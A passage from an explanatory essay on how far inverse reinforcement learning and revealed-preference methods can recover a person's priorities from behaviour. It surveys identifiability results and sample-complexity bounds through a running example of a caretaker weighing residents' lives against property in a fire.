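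If a person gives up some reward to keep their choices more random, and the learner knows how strongly they do this, then even unlimited observation in a single environment provably leaves one number per state undetermined. In a building with 100 states and five actions in each, there are 500 rewards to find. The person's policy, meaning the probability of each action in each state, supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to one. The missing 100 numbers are the values of the states, meaning the total reward the person expects from each state onward. Any choice of these values yields exactly one set of rewards that fits the policy. This happens because behaviour reflects only the sum of immediate and future rewards, so a learner can always attribute more of an action's appeal to one and less to the other.

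A second environment with the same reward can break this deadlock. A false reward survives only if some shaping hides it in the first environment and some shaping, perhaps a different one, hides it in the second. In symbols, there must be potentials Φ and Ψ with

Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) = Ψ(s) − γ̃ Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′)

for every state and action, where γ̃ and p̃ belong to the second environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in this way. Constant potentials always satisfy the equation, but they only add the same amount to every reward. Two environments are "sufficiently different" if the equation forces at least one of the potentials to be constant. Cao and colleagues prove that the learner can then recover the reward up to that added amount, or else discover that no single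 reward explains both policies.

For example, the reward of 1,100 for the trip to the basement fitted the caretaker's behaviour in the first building. In the second building, where insurers collect the archive, the same reward predicts that the caretaker will usually abandon the resident. Observing the caretaker there would show that the reward is wrong.

It is hard to tell from this equation whether two environments are sufficiently different. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. With n states there are 2n unknowns, the values of Φ and Ψ in each state, and one equation for every state and action. The environments are sufficiently different exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations are independent, which determines all the unknowns except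 for one shared constant. They generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all 100 passed. So did two versions of a 100-square grid in which moves went astray at different rates, and two agents on the same grid that differed only in their discount factors.

These are easy cases, because random environments differ in almost every respect. Two real apartment blocks may be so alike that they barely pass the test. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can then produce large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues add that the test is very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities, and give a safety margin that grows with those errors. The learner also needs the same reward to apply in both places. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person in an environment that changes over time. For the caretaker, this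 might mean watching before and after the landlord installs sprinklers.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can fully identify the reward if the state includes a variable that changes independently of everything else, including what the person does. The caretaker may love sunshine or hate it, but cannot affect the weather, so no choice will ever depend on this preference. For the same reason, not knowing it is harmless. Not knowing would matter much more if the variable were the number of residents alive. If nothing the caretaker did could change anybody's risk of death, the caretaker's choices would not reveal the weight placed on lives, and a learner that later gained the power to save people would not know that weight.

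Knowing which features make up the reward can help with such variables. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. Two environments gave 552 independent equations, but 799 were required. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the learner could recover the weights exactly. Their theorem requires that no feature is a fixed combination of the others, a condition that fails when every action saves £200,000 of property per life saved.

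A learner may also be able to act well without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that if observing behaviour in a third environment would not narrow the possible rewards, then every reward consistent with behaviour in the first two leads to optimal behaviour in the third. In a simulated grid with random wind, observing four agents facing different wind patterns was enough to predict the best behaviour under any other pattern, even though the reward still could not be identified.

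All these results assume exponential discounting, which gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of γᵗ. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive evidence that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is 1/(1 + kt). Such people can change their minds without learning anything new. In one example with k = 1, joining a gym costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16 and the benefit one step later is 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the behaviour of people who discount this way contains too little information to identify the policy that is best by their own preferences.

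### Comparing outcomes and comparing decisions

Designers could show people pairs of recordings and ask which is better, instead of watching the caretaker act. Skalse and colleagues examined these comparisons too. The table gives their results for unlimited data from one environment, assuming that β is known wherever choices are noisy. The last column applies them to lives and property when the reward is not restricted to a weighted sum of features.

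| Data | What stays open | Could the learner get lives and property the wrong way round? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal choices | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | Yes, at any stakes the choices don't cover |
| Noisily rational choices | Shaping and redistribution | Yes, through redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of events that cannot be reached | No, if some histories save only one of the two |
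| Noisy comparisons of short stretches | Only the rewards of impossible events | No, if some stretches save only one of the two |
| Error-free comparisons of short stretches | Scaling, and in some environments any change that keeps rewards in the same order and zero at zero | Not for certain outcomes, but possibly for risky actions |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the error rate shows how close two options are in value. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage holds only if the comparisons are repeated without limit and the errors follow the assumed formula exactly.

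The table also takes for granted that people compare what happens in the recordings. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question this. Most methods assume that people prefer the recording with the larger sum of rewards, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They propose that people go by regret instead, meaning the total amount by which each action fell short of the best one available:

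regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)],

where V(s) is the value of the best action in state s, and Q(s, a) the value of the action taken.

A viewer might compare two recordings of the fire. In the first, the caretaker goes upstairs but reaches the resident too late, and the archive burns. In the second, the caretaker saves the archive without trying to reach the resident, who dies. If the viewer values a life at £1 million and judges by outcomes, they prefer the second recording, because it saves an archive worth £200,000 and the first saves nothing. If they judge by decisions, they prefer the first, which has no regret. The second has a regret of £300,000, because the caretaker gave up an even chance of saving a life, worth £500,000, to save the archive. A learner that treats a judgement of outcomes as a judgement of decisions would wrongly conclude that the viewer values the archive above an even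 chance of saving a life.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the optimal policies, with or without errors, whereas comparisons based on partial return may not, even without errors. In their example, a person can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning an amount the learner doesn't know. The gamble is worth taking only if a win is worth more than 10. A viewer who judges outcomes by partial return ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last, whether a win is worth 9 or 11. A viewer who judges decisions by regret ranks both results of the gamble above the safe option if a win is worth 11 and below it if a win is worth 9, so these rankings show whether the gamble is worth taking.

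Adding a constant to every reward can do more damage when a task ends on reaching a goal than it did with the caretaker's endless rounds. With a reward of −1 per step, the best policy reaches the goal as quickly as possible. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, and the best policy then avoids the goal. If people compare equally long recordings by partial return, their choices cannot distinguish these two rewards, even when they make errors, because the constant adds the same amount to both sides. Their choices can distinguish the rewards if they judge by regret instead.

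Knox and colleagues then tested which model fits real answers. They taught people to drive a delivery van around a simulated town and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The regret model predicted these answers better, and rewards learned with it led to better driving. People may not judge rescues in the same way, because the participants had practised the driving task and the regret model assumes that viewers can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can give either kind of judgement, depending on their training and how the question is presented. If so, designers should tell viewers of the fire whether to judge the result or the choice.

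### When choice experiments converge on one preference

Economists have studied a more controlled version of the problem. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an experimenter offers a person one pair of options after another and looks for a preference that fits all the answers. Total indifference always fits, for the same reason that a reward of zero fits any behaviour. The paper gives conditions under which this problem disappears and the preferences that fit converge on a single one as the answers accumulate.

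Some of the conditions restrict the preferences that the experimenter considers:

- They must be continuous, so that a clear preference between two options survives a small enough change to either. A lexicographic ordering fails, because the tiniest extra chance of saving a life overturns any advantage in property. Chambers and colleagues say that without continuity no finite amount of data supports meaningful inference.
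- They must be locally strict. Whenever one option is at least as good as another, there are options very close to the two for which the preference is definite. This excludes broad regions of indifference.
- The set of candidates must be closed, which means that a sequence of candidates cannot converge on something outside the set. Otherwise the experimenter can always construct a series of preferences that fit every answer so far and drift towards total indifference.

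A learner that assumes a weighted sum of lives and property, with each life worth somewhere between £1,000 and £1 billion, meets all three.

The remaining condition is that the options come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of lives and property, and that the experimenter eventually asks about every pair of options used. Watching a caretaker rarely comes close to meeting this condition. In the building where every precaution saved £200,000 of property per life, all the options lay along a single line, so the learner never saw a choice between points on either side of it, whereas an experimenter can ask about such a choice.

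Recovering someone's preferences is also not quite the same as recovering numbers that describe them. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that a series of utility functions, which play the role of rewards here, can fit ever more choices without approaching the true one, even when theory says that only one utility function of the right form represents the preferences. The paper also proves that this problem disappears for a broad class of models when the options are sums of money that depend on chance and the person always prefers more money, whatever happens. For the caretaker's learner, this is a reason to check the choices a fitted reward predicts before trusting its weights.

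The 2017 results also cover people who make mistakes. The experimenter draws options at random from the whole range and picks the candidate that contradicts the fewest answers. This converges on the true preference if the person is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one and the draws almost never produce exact ties. The experimenter doesn't need to know how often errors occur or what causes them, so the method avoids the risk of estimating e from easy choices and applying it to hard ones.

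For candidate sets that are not too flexible, Chambers and colleagues also bound the number of questions required. To get within a chosen distance of the true preference with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to ask a number proportional to

(1/r²) × ln(1/δ).

Here r measures how much better the true preference predicts the answers than any candidate further from it than the chosen distance. If a wrong candidate disagrees with the true preference on only a few questions, r is small. Making those questions ten times rarer makes r ten times smaller and the bound a hundred times larger. In the earlier calculation with two orderings and a known error share, the same change multiplied the average number of observations by only ten. The bound gives a number of questions that is guaranteed to be enough, but the experimenter may need far fewer.

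## Proved bounds on the number of demonstrations

An upper bound on sample complexity is a number of observations that is always enough for a particular method. A lower bound is a number such that at least one problem can't be solved by any method with fewer observations. For ranking ten priorities with error-free comparisons, both bounds are 22, but in IRL they are usually far apart.

The theorems also count different things, such as stretches of behaviour, purchases or tests of how a building responds to an action. Amin, Jiang and Singh's count of surprises limits the learner's mistakes rather than its observations. Most of the theorems do not guarantee a correct ordering. They use ε for the error the designers will tolerate and δ for the probability that the learner exceeds it.

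### Enough demonstrations to imitate an expert

Abbeel and Ng calculated how many trajectories are enough for their algorithm to perform nearly as well as the expert. A trajectory is one long stretch of behaviour from a random starting state. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of k features, each between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. Then

m = 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

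trajectories suffice. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's expected total, measured by the expert's true reward, falls short of the expert's by at most ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers:

| Features | Trajectories if γ = 0.9 | Trajectories if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| 1,000 | 212 million | 21.2 billion |

Abbeel and Ng cut off each trajectory once the remaining rewards could add no more than ε, which happens after about 44 steps when γ is 0.9. The smallest number of trajectories in the table therefore requires observing 53 million steps, or about 144,000 years of behavior if the caretaker takes one step a day.

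The discount factor matters so much partly because the formula measures error in absolute terms. The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the left column and 100 in the right, so an error of 0.1 is 1% of the first and 0.1% of the second. If the designers accepted an error of 1% of the largest total, they would need 1.2 million trajectories for ten features in either column. If they accepted 10%, they would need about 12,000.

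In the proof, the learner estimates the expert's expected total for each feature by averaging over trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its true value, bounds the chance that any one estimate is badly wrong. Adding up these chances for all k features produces the formula's ln(2k/δ) term. Abbeel and Ng then require the whole list of estimates to lie within ε/2 of the true list, so each estimate must be accurate to within ε/(2√k). The number of trajectories grows with the inverse square of this allowed error, which puts the factor k at the front of the formula.

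That last requirement is stricter than necessary. Because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, errors of ε/2 in every feature change the value of a policy by at most ε/2. An algorithm that limited the largest error, instead of the distance, would not need the factor of k at the front of the bound. With γ = 0.9, it would need 120,000 trajectories for ten features and 212,000 for a thousand. Abbeel and Ng showed only that their number is enough, and fewer trajectories would also meet this goal.

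Their experiments needed far fewer trajectories. In one, an agent moved around a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. The formula gives about a billion trajectories for this case at the same accuracy, but the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few. In another, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm could imitate each style from a single demonstration.

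The weights the algorithm learned were less reliable. When the driver's highest priority was to avoid collisions, the algorithm gave collisions the most negative weight of those reported. But when the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, it gave collisions a small positive weight, which implies a slight preference for colliding. Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

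The guarantee also allows a learner to get rare conflicts wrong. Suppose the learner copies the caretaker perfectly except in fires, when it always saves the archive instead of the resident, and each such mistake reduces the reward by 1 unit. If a fire breaks out with probability q at each step, the expected loss is q/(1 − γ), which is within ε when q is at most ε(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the learner could choose wrongly in every fire and still meet the guarantee, as long as fires came no more than once in 100 steps on average.

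### When the learner knows the behaviour but not the building

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the number of trajectories a learner needs grows at least in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of states. Going from 10 states to 1,000 therefore multiplies the bound by 300. Their learner already knows the expert's whole policy and has to find a reward that makes it optimal. It uses trajectories only to learn how the environment responds to each action.

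To prove this, they constructed a large family of problems with two actions. In every problem, the expert's action leads to each of the n states with equal probability. The other action leads to them with slightly different probabilities, which vary from problem to problem. Each problem has its own reward, which makes the expert's action best in that problem and in none of the others. A learner can therefore find a correct reward only by working out which problem it faces. Fano's inequality, a more general version of the bit-counting argument for rankings, gives the minimum number of observations needed to tell the problems apart.

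In the caretaker example, the learner would start out knowing what the caretaker does in every situation. It would then study what happens when a corridor stays blocked or an alarm goes untested. The bound therefore does not limit how long anyone must watch the caretaker. A correct answer also does not settle the ordering of priorities, because rewards with opposite orderings can make the same policy optimal.

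A different approach is to look for the whole feasible reward set instead of a single reward. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks with S states, A actions and a fixed number of stages, H, in which every reward lies between −1 and 1. They define the distance between two rewards as the largest difference between them for any state, action and stage. The learner succeeds if every reward in its estimated set is within ε of some reward in the true set, and every reward in the true set is within ε of some reward in the estimate. On the hardest problems, it needs on average at least

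(1/1024) × (H³SA/ε²) × (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5)

samples. The theorem applies when δ is at most 1/32 and there are at least nine states, two actions and twelve stages. With ten states, two actions, twelve stages, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the formula gives about 12,600. If the transition probabilities are the same at every stage, a similar formula gives about 2,100.

These are also samples of the environment, because the theorem assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy. For each sample, the learner picks a state, an action and a stage, and sees which state comes next. One construction in the proof shows why the learner needs these samples. Suppose the caretaker always takes the front stairs to reach a resident, and every route has the same chance of success except one, which is slightly better. If the caretaker passes up the better route, they must have some other reason to prefer the stairs,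 so the rewards that fit the behaviour depend on which route is better. The learner has to try the routes to find out.

Metelli and colleagues also proved that a simple method, which samples every state, action and stage equally often, matches the lower bound except for logarithmic factors. But for the example with ten states, their upper bound is about 3.6 billion samples, nearly 300,000 times the lower bound. The number a learner needs could lie anywhere between the two.

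Even a perfect estimate of the feasible set does not determine which priority ranks higher when both orderings fit the behaviour, as in the building with £200,000 of property per life.

### How a small error can reverse an ordering

The learner can estimate the feasible set from samples because small errors in the transition probabilities change the set only slightly. Metelli and colleagues proved this for rewards that can take any value between −1 and 1 for each state, action and stage. They also showed that this property fails if the reward depends only on the state, which is a common assumption in IRL.

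Suppose that closing a fire door raises a sleeping resident's chance of survival from 50% to 50.5%, and that the caretaker always closes it. If the caretaker cares only about whether the resident survives, closing the door shows that the caretaker wants the resident to live. But a learner that estimated the chance of survival with the door closed at 49.5% would conclude that the caretaker wanted the resident to die. The learner would need data from about 27,000 fires in which the door was closed to have a 95% chance of correctly estimating that this chance is above 50%. Watching the caretaker more closely would not correct the error, which is about how the door affects survival.

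A learner that considers unrestricted rewards avoids this sudden reversal because it can also explain the behaviour by supposing that the caretaker values closing doors for its own sake. But then closing the door no longer shows whether the caretaker wants the resident to live. Assuming that only outcomes matter lets the learner infer the ordering from behaviour, but the inferred ordering then depends on small facts about the building.

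Metelli and colleagues found similar jumps under two other common restrictions. One requires the reward to stay the same at every stage. The other requires the best action to beat the alternatives by a minimum margin. In their example of the margin restriction, a small error in the transition probabilities leaves no reward that fits the behaviour.

### Finding out what the person does

In a separate theorem, Metelli and colleagues assume that the learner knows the environment but not the person's policy, and that it can ask what the person does in any state at any stage. If the person always does the same thing in a given state and stage, one question for each combination of state and stage is enough. That makes 120 questions in the example with ten states and twelve stages.

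The problem is harder if the person sometimes has several equally good actions and picks among them at random. Let π_min be the smallest probability with which the person takes any action that they take at all. On the hardest problems, the learner then needs on average at least

SH ln(1/δ) / (8 ln(1/(1 − π_min)))

answers. For the same example, with δ = 1/32, this gives:

| Probability of the rarest optimal action (π_min) | Minimum number of answers |
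|---|---|
| 0.1 | 490 |
| 0.01 | 5,170 |
| 0.001 | 52,000 |

The number of demonstrations needed grows without limit as the rarest action becomes rarer. Under this model, an action the person takes even occasionally must be exactly as good as the best alternative, but an action they never take could be as bad as the model allows. Missing a rare action can therefore make the learner's feasible set wrong by at least 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The learner only needs to observe whether the person ever takes an action, because how often they take it makes no difference to its reward.

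This model therefore can't describe a person who makes mistakes. If the caretaker went to the basement by mistake in 5% of fires, the learner would infer that saving the archive and having an even chance of saving the resident were equally valuable. A noisily rational caretaker takes every available action some of the time, so the learner would have to treat all of them as equally good. The only rewards that fit would be zero for everything and versions of zero altered by potential shaping, from which the learner could infer nothing about the value of lives or property.

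Both of Metelli and colleagues' theorems also let the learner choose any state, so they leave out the time spent waiting for rare situations. Divided equally, the 490 answers come to about four for each state and stage. Designers could ask the caretaker about a fire four times in an afternoon, but a learner that only watched would need about 11 years to see four fires in a building where one broke out every 1,000 days.

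The lower bounds can be extended to learners that are given only trajectories, but Metelli and colleagues explain that the guarantee must then change, because such a learner may almost never reach some states and so cannot guarantee a small error in all of them. They suggest averaging the error over the states a policy visits, using the policy that makes this average largest. If no policy often leads to a fire, the learner's reward for fires can be completely wrong without adding much to its measured error.

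### Learning an ordering from purchases

Economists have long studied revealed preference, the problem of inferring what people value from what they buy at different prices. Some of their results come closest to a bound for priority orderings. Suppose the landlord gives the caretaker a yearly budget for improvements, and both the budget and the prices vary. The caretaker can buy all or part of a new alarm system, waterproof shelving for the archive, and other goods.

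*Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) analyses buyers who value a purchase as a weighted sum of the amounts of d goods. Such a buyer does best by ranking the goods by value per pound and buying down the list until the money runs out. If the caretaker buys a whole alarm system for £3,000 before any shelving at £1,000, the alarms must be worth at least three times as much as the shelving. If the alarms cost £5,000 the next year and the caretaker buys the shelving first, the alarms are worth at most five times as much. The algorithm keeps a range like this for every pair of goods and narrows it when a purchase rules out part of it.

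They proved that a number of purchases proportional to

(d²/δ) × ln(d²/δ)

is enough. In their theorem, δ is both the share of future purchases that the learner may predict wrongly and the probability that it does worse than this. For ten goods and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 15,200.

In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) reduced the growth in the number of purchases needed from d² to d, where d is the number of goods. For ten goods, this saves roughly a factor of ten. If ε is the share of wrong predictions and δ the probability of failure, a number of purchases proportional to (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε is enough, and on some problems a number proportional to (d − 1 + ln(1/δ))/ε is necessary. The two bounds agree apart from a logarithm and the constants. The improvement comes from fitting one weight to each good so that the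 weights explain all the purchases at once, instead of treating every pair of goods separately. About d of the purchases then contain enough information to reconstruct the learned rule.

Balcan and colleagues extend the result to complete rankings, with the same upper bound. The learner sees how the person ranks all the goods by value per pound at various prices, and has to predict the ranking at new prices. The ranking depends on the prices, as it should if the person has an exchange rate. For example, the caretaker might rank alarms above shelving when alarms cost £3,000 and below it when they cost £5,000.

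The guarantee limits only the share of errors across future situations drawn from the same distribution as the data. If two goods conflict in one situation in 10,000, the learner can get every such conflict wrong and still meet the guarantee, unless ε is below 1/10,000. For ten goods, d/ε is 100,000 at that value of ε.

Both theorems assume that the buyer never makes a mistake. Balcan and colleagues also consider a person who follows a weighted sum in all but a share η of purchases. The guarantee is then only that the learner will be wrong in at most η + ε of future cases. If η is 5% and conflicts between lives and property make up 1% of purchases, the learner could misjudge every conflict and still meet this bound.

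These modest numbers also depend on assuming a weighted sum. Zadimoghaddam and Roth cite a proof by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra that no finite number of purchases allows useful predictions if the learner assumes only that people prefer more of each good to less. Also assuming that each extra unit is worth no more than the one before doesn't help, according to Balcan and colleagues. But if someone wants goods only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, the number of purchases needed doesn't grow with the number of goods. If human values vary along only a few dimensions, as some researchers claim, d could be small even for a long list of priorities.

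### Faster rates when choices are noisy

Two recent analyses of entropy-regularised IRL allow for noise by assuming that a person gives up some reward to make their choices more random. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) covers rewards that are weighted sums of d features. The learner knows the environment, observes n independent trajectories, and looks for the weights that best explain them.

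Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure success partly by how hard it is to tell the learned policy from the person. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average gain in log-odds per trajectory for an observer trying to decide which of the two produced it. Earlier upper bounds on this divergence for entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories, so reducing the bound to a tenth took 100 times as many trajectories. They proved a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many are enough.

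If the model describes the person correctly and the environment is deterministic, standard large-sample theory gives an average divergence between the person and the learned copy of about d/(2n), where d is the number of features and n the number of trajectories. With ten features, 500 trajectories bring it down to about 0.01. An observer who started at even odds would then need about 460 more trajectories to be 99 to 1 sure whether they came from the person or the copy. With 1,000 features, the same accuracy takes 50,000 trajectories. These numbers are far below Abbeel and Ng's, but they rest on a much stronger assumption about how people choose, and they are approximations that improve as n grows.

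A close copy of the caretaker can still rank property above lives when the caretaker does the opposite. With an error share of 0.1, such a copy differs from the caretaker by 1.76 in log-odds per conflict. If fewer than one trajectory in 176 contains a conflict, this difference adds less than 0.01 to the average. The copy would pass the test even though it usually left residents to die in fires.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound the error in the weights, which affects the ordering more directly. The squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, so halving the error itself still takes four times as many trajectories. Their lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate when n is large, even if the designers already know the approximate weights. They leave open whether any practical algorithm makes the best possible use of the data in environments that involve chance.

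Their measure counts an error in the weights more heavily if it would change behaviour more. The theorem requires every possible error to have some effect on behaviour, so it doesn't apply if lives and property never conflict. If they rarely conflict, the theorem applies but its guarantee is weak. If conflicts are ten times rarer, the squared error in the balance between lives and property can be ten times larger for the same measured error.

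The bounds hold even if no reward of the assumed form reproduces the person's behaviour. But the learner then approaches the weights that fit best, which may rank lives and property differently than the person does.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that watches one person continuously, so each observation depends on the one before. This is closer to the caretaker's case than a set of independent trajectories. The learner estimates how likely the person is to take each action in each state, then works out a reward from these probabilities. The paper bounds the errors in both steps and proves a lower bound for one family of rewards.

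But the reward they recover is partly a matter of convention, because many rewards fit the same behaviour and they use a least-squares rule to select one. They say that this does not remove the ambiguity. More data would bring the learner closer to the selected reward, even if that reward ranked the caretaker's priorities incorrectly.

### The bounds compared

In the table, "enough" marks an upper bound and "necessary" a lower bound. The examples use the values of ε and δ given above.

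| Result | What it counts | What the learner achieves | Size | Does it cover the ordering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Trajectories (enough) | Performance within ε of the expert's | 1.2 million to 21.2 billion for 10 to 1,000 features | No |
| Komanduru and Honorio | Trajectories, with the policy known (necessary) | A reward that makes the known policy optimal | Order n log n for n states | No |
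| Metelli and colleagues, known policy | Samples of the environment (necessary) | The feasible reward set to within ε | 12,600 for 10 states, 2 actions and 12 stages | Only if all feasible rewards agree on it |
| Metelli and colleagues, unknown policy | Answers about what the person does (necessary) | The feasible reward set to within ε | 490 to 52,000 as the rarest optimal action falls from 10% to 0.1% | Only if all feasible rewards agree on it |
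| Zadimoghaddam and Roth | Purchases (enough) | Correct predictions in all but a share δ of cases | Order d²/δ for d goods, ignoring logarithms | Indirectly, through ranges for exchange rates |
| Balcan and colleagues | Purchases or observed rankings (enough, and nearly necessary) | Correct predictions in all but a share ε of cases | Order d/ε for d goods, ignoring logarithms | Yes, except in situations rarer than ε |
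| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Trajectories (enough, and nearly necessary if nothing is left to chance) | Behaviour and weights close to the person's | About 500 for 10 features and a divergence of 0.01 | Yes, with enough data, if the model is right and conflicts occur |
| Belomestny and colleagues | Successive observations of one person (enough) | One reward selected by a least-squares rule | Depends on how complex the policy may be | No |

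## Telling a strict priority from a large weight

Bounds for weighted sums assume the caretaker has some exchange rate between lives and property. A caretaker with a lexicographic ordering, who puts lives strictly first, has no such rate. Suppose this caretaker has always let property burn when that was the only way to save someone for certain, and the most valuable property lost this way was worth £1 million. The record fits every exchange rate above £1 million per life as well as it fits a lexicographic ordering.

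Further observations can raise this minimum. When an error-free caretaker gives up property to save lives, their exchange rate must be at least the value of the property divided by the expected number of lives saved. Giving up £1 million to cut someone's risk of death by one in a thousand would put the rate at £1 billion per life or more. But no finite amount of data can prove that a priority is strict, because there is always a largest ratio in the record, and a caretaker whose rate was slightly above it would have made the same choices.

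A single error-free choice to accept a slightly higher risk of death for the sake of property rules out a strict priority for lives. If the caretaker sometimes errs, a few such choices are still strong evidence against one.

A learner could come to believe that a strict priority is probable, but how probable would depend mostly on its starting assumptions. Suppose it begins at even odds between a strict priority and a finite rate, and divides the possible rates, from £10,000 to £1 trillion per life, into eight equally likely ranges, each spanning a factor of ten. Learning that any finite rate must be above £1 million rules out two of these ranges, which raises the probability of a strict priority from 50% to 57%. A minimum of £1 billion raises it to 73%. If the designers had allowed for rates up to £10²⁰, the same £1 billion minimum would raise it to only 59%.

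### When the options cover every possible amount

A strict priority differs from a large weight when the options are unlimited. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no single utility function can represent a lexicographic ordering of two goods that both vary continuously.

Suppose such a function existed for expected lives saved and property saved. For any given number of lives, the caretaker prefers saving £1,000 of property to saving none, so the function must give the two outcomes different values, with an interval between them. The caretaker always prefers saving more lives, whatever happens to the property, so the intervals for different numbers of lives cannot overlap. Each interval contains at least one fraction, such as 3/8, so every possible number of expected lives would have a fraction of its own. But all the fractions fit in a single list, and no list can contain every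 point on a continuous scale such as expected lives, so the function cannot exist.

The argument fails if lives come only in whole numbers. In that case the reward n + p/(p + 1), where n is the number of lives saved and p is the value in pounds of the property saved, ranks all certain outcomes lexicographically, because the property term never reaches 1. But this reward goes wrong when outcomes are uncertain. An even chance of saving the resident has an expected reward of 0.5, and saving the £200,000 archive for certain has a reward of 0.999995, so a learner that maximised expected reward would go to the basement for the archive instead of trying to save the resident from the fire.

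### What designers gain by assuming strictness

Designers who cannot prove that a priority is strict can still assume it, which leaves far fewer possibilities. Suppose each option either has or lacks each of k attributes, and the designers know whether having or lacking each one is better. A lexicographic learner then only has to find the order of the attributes, and there are k! possible orders.

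A standard argument from learning theory gives a number of comparisons that is always enough. If a candidate mispredicts more than a share ε of comparisons, the chance that it fits m random, error-free comparisons is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than exp(−εm). Adding up this chance over all k! candidates and requiring the total to be at most δ gives

m ≥ (ln k! + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With ten attributes, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives (15.1 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 1,800 comparisons. With 95% confidence, any ordering that fits all of them will predict at least 99% of future comparisons correctly.

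The guarantee covers the top of the ordering much better than the bottom. Suppose every option has each attribute with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The two highest attributes conflict in one comparison in eight. The two lowest matter only if the options tie on the other eight, so a conflict between them decides one comparison in 2,048. An ordering that is right 99% of the time must have the first four attributes in the correct places, but it could still swap the fifth and sixth, or put the last four in reverse order. After 1,800 comparisons, there is still a 41% chance that the learner has seen no comparison that shows which of the last two ranks higher.

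Assuming a strict priority also lets a learner predict choices at stakes it has never seen. If the caretaker gives up a £200,000 archive for an even chance of saving the resident, the learner will predict the same choice for an archive worth £600,000 or £60 million. If the assumption is right, the learner needs far fewer observations. But if the caretaker values a life at £1 million, an even chance of saving one is worth £500,000, and the prediction is wrong at £600,000.

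### Finding the order of yes-or-no attributes

Schmitt and Martignon (2006) studied this problem in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* for rules such as "take the best", a psychological model of quick judgements. In the original example, people guess which of two German cities is larger by checking clues in order, such as whether each has a top-division football team, and stop at the first clue on which the cities differ.

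If the learner does not know which value of each clue is better, there are n! × 2ⁿ possible rules for n clues. The VC dimension of this class, the largest number of comparisons for which each possible combination of answers is produced by some rule, is exactly n. By a general theorem, the number of examples a learner needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension, and therefore to the number of clues. Counting the rules alone would suggest slightly faster growth.

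Part of their proof shows that, with yes-or-no clues, a weighted sum can reproduce any lexicographic rule exactly if each weight is twice the next. For ten clues, the weights could be 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1. The first clue then outweighs all the others together, which add up to 511. If the caretaker's options differed only in whether they had certain features, even a record of every possible comparison would fit both a strict ordering and a weighted sum.

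Finding the ordering is easy if the data contain no errors. An algorithm picks a clue that makes the fewest wrong predictions, sets aside every comparison this clue separates, and repeats with the rest. Schmitt and Martignon prove that this finds an ordering that fits all the data whenever one exists.

Errors make the computation much harder. Finding the ordering with the fewest mistakes is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every long list. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a result within a fixed multiple of the fewest mistakes. In one example with six clues and six comparisons, the simple algorithm gets all six comparisons wrong, while another ordering gets only two wrong. A computer can try all 3,628,800 orderings of ten priorities, but twenty priorities have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

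### Learning from chosen items alone

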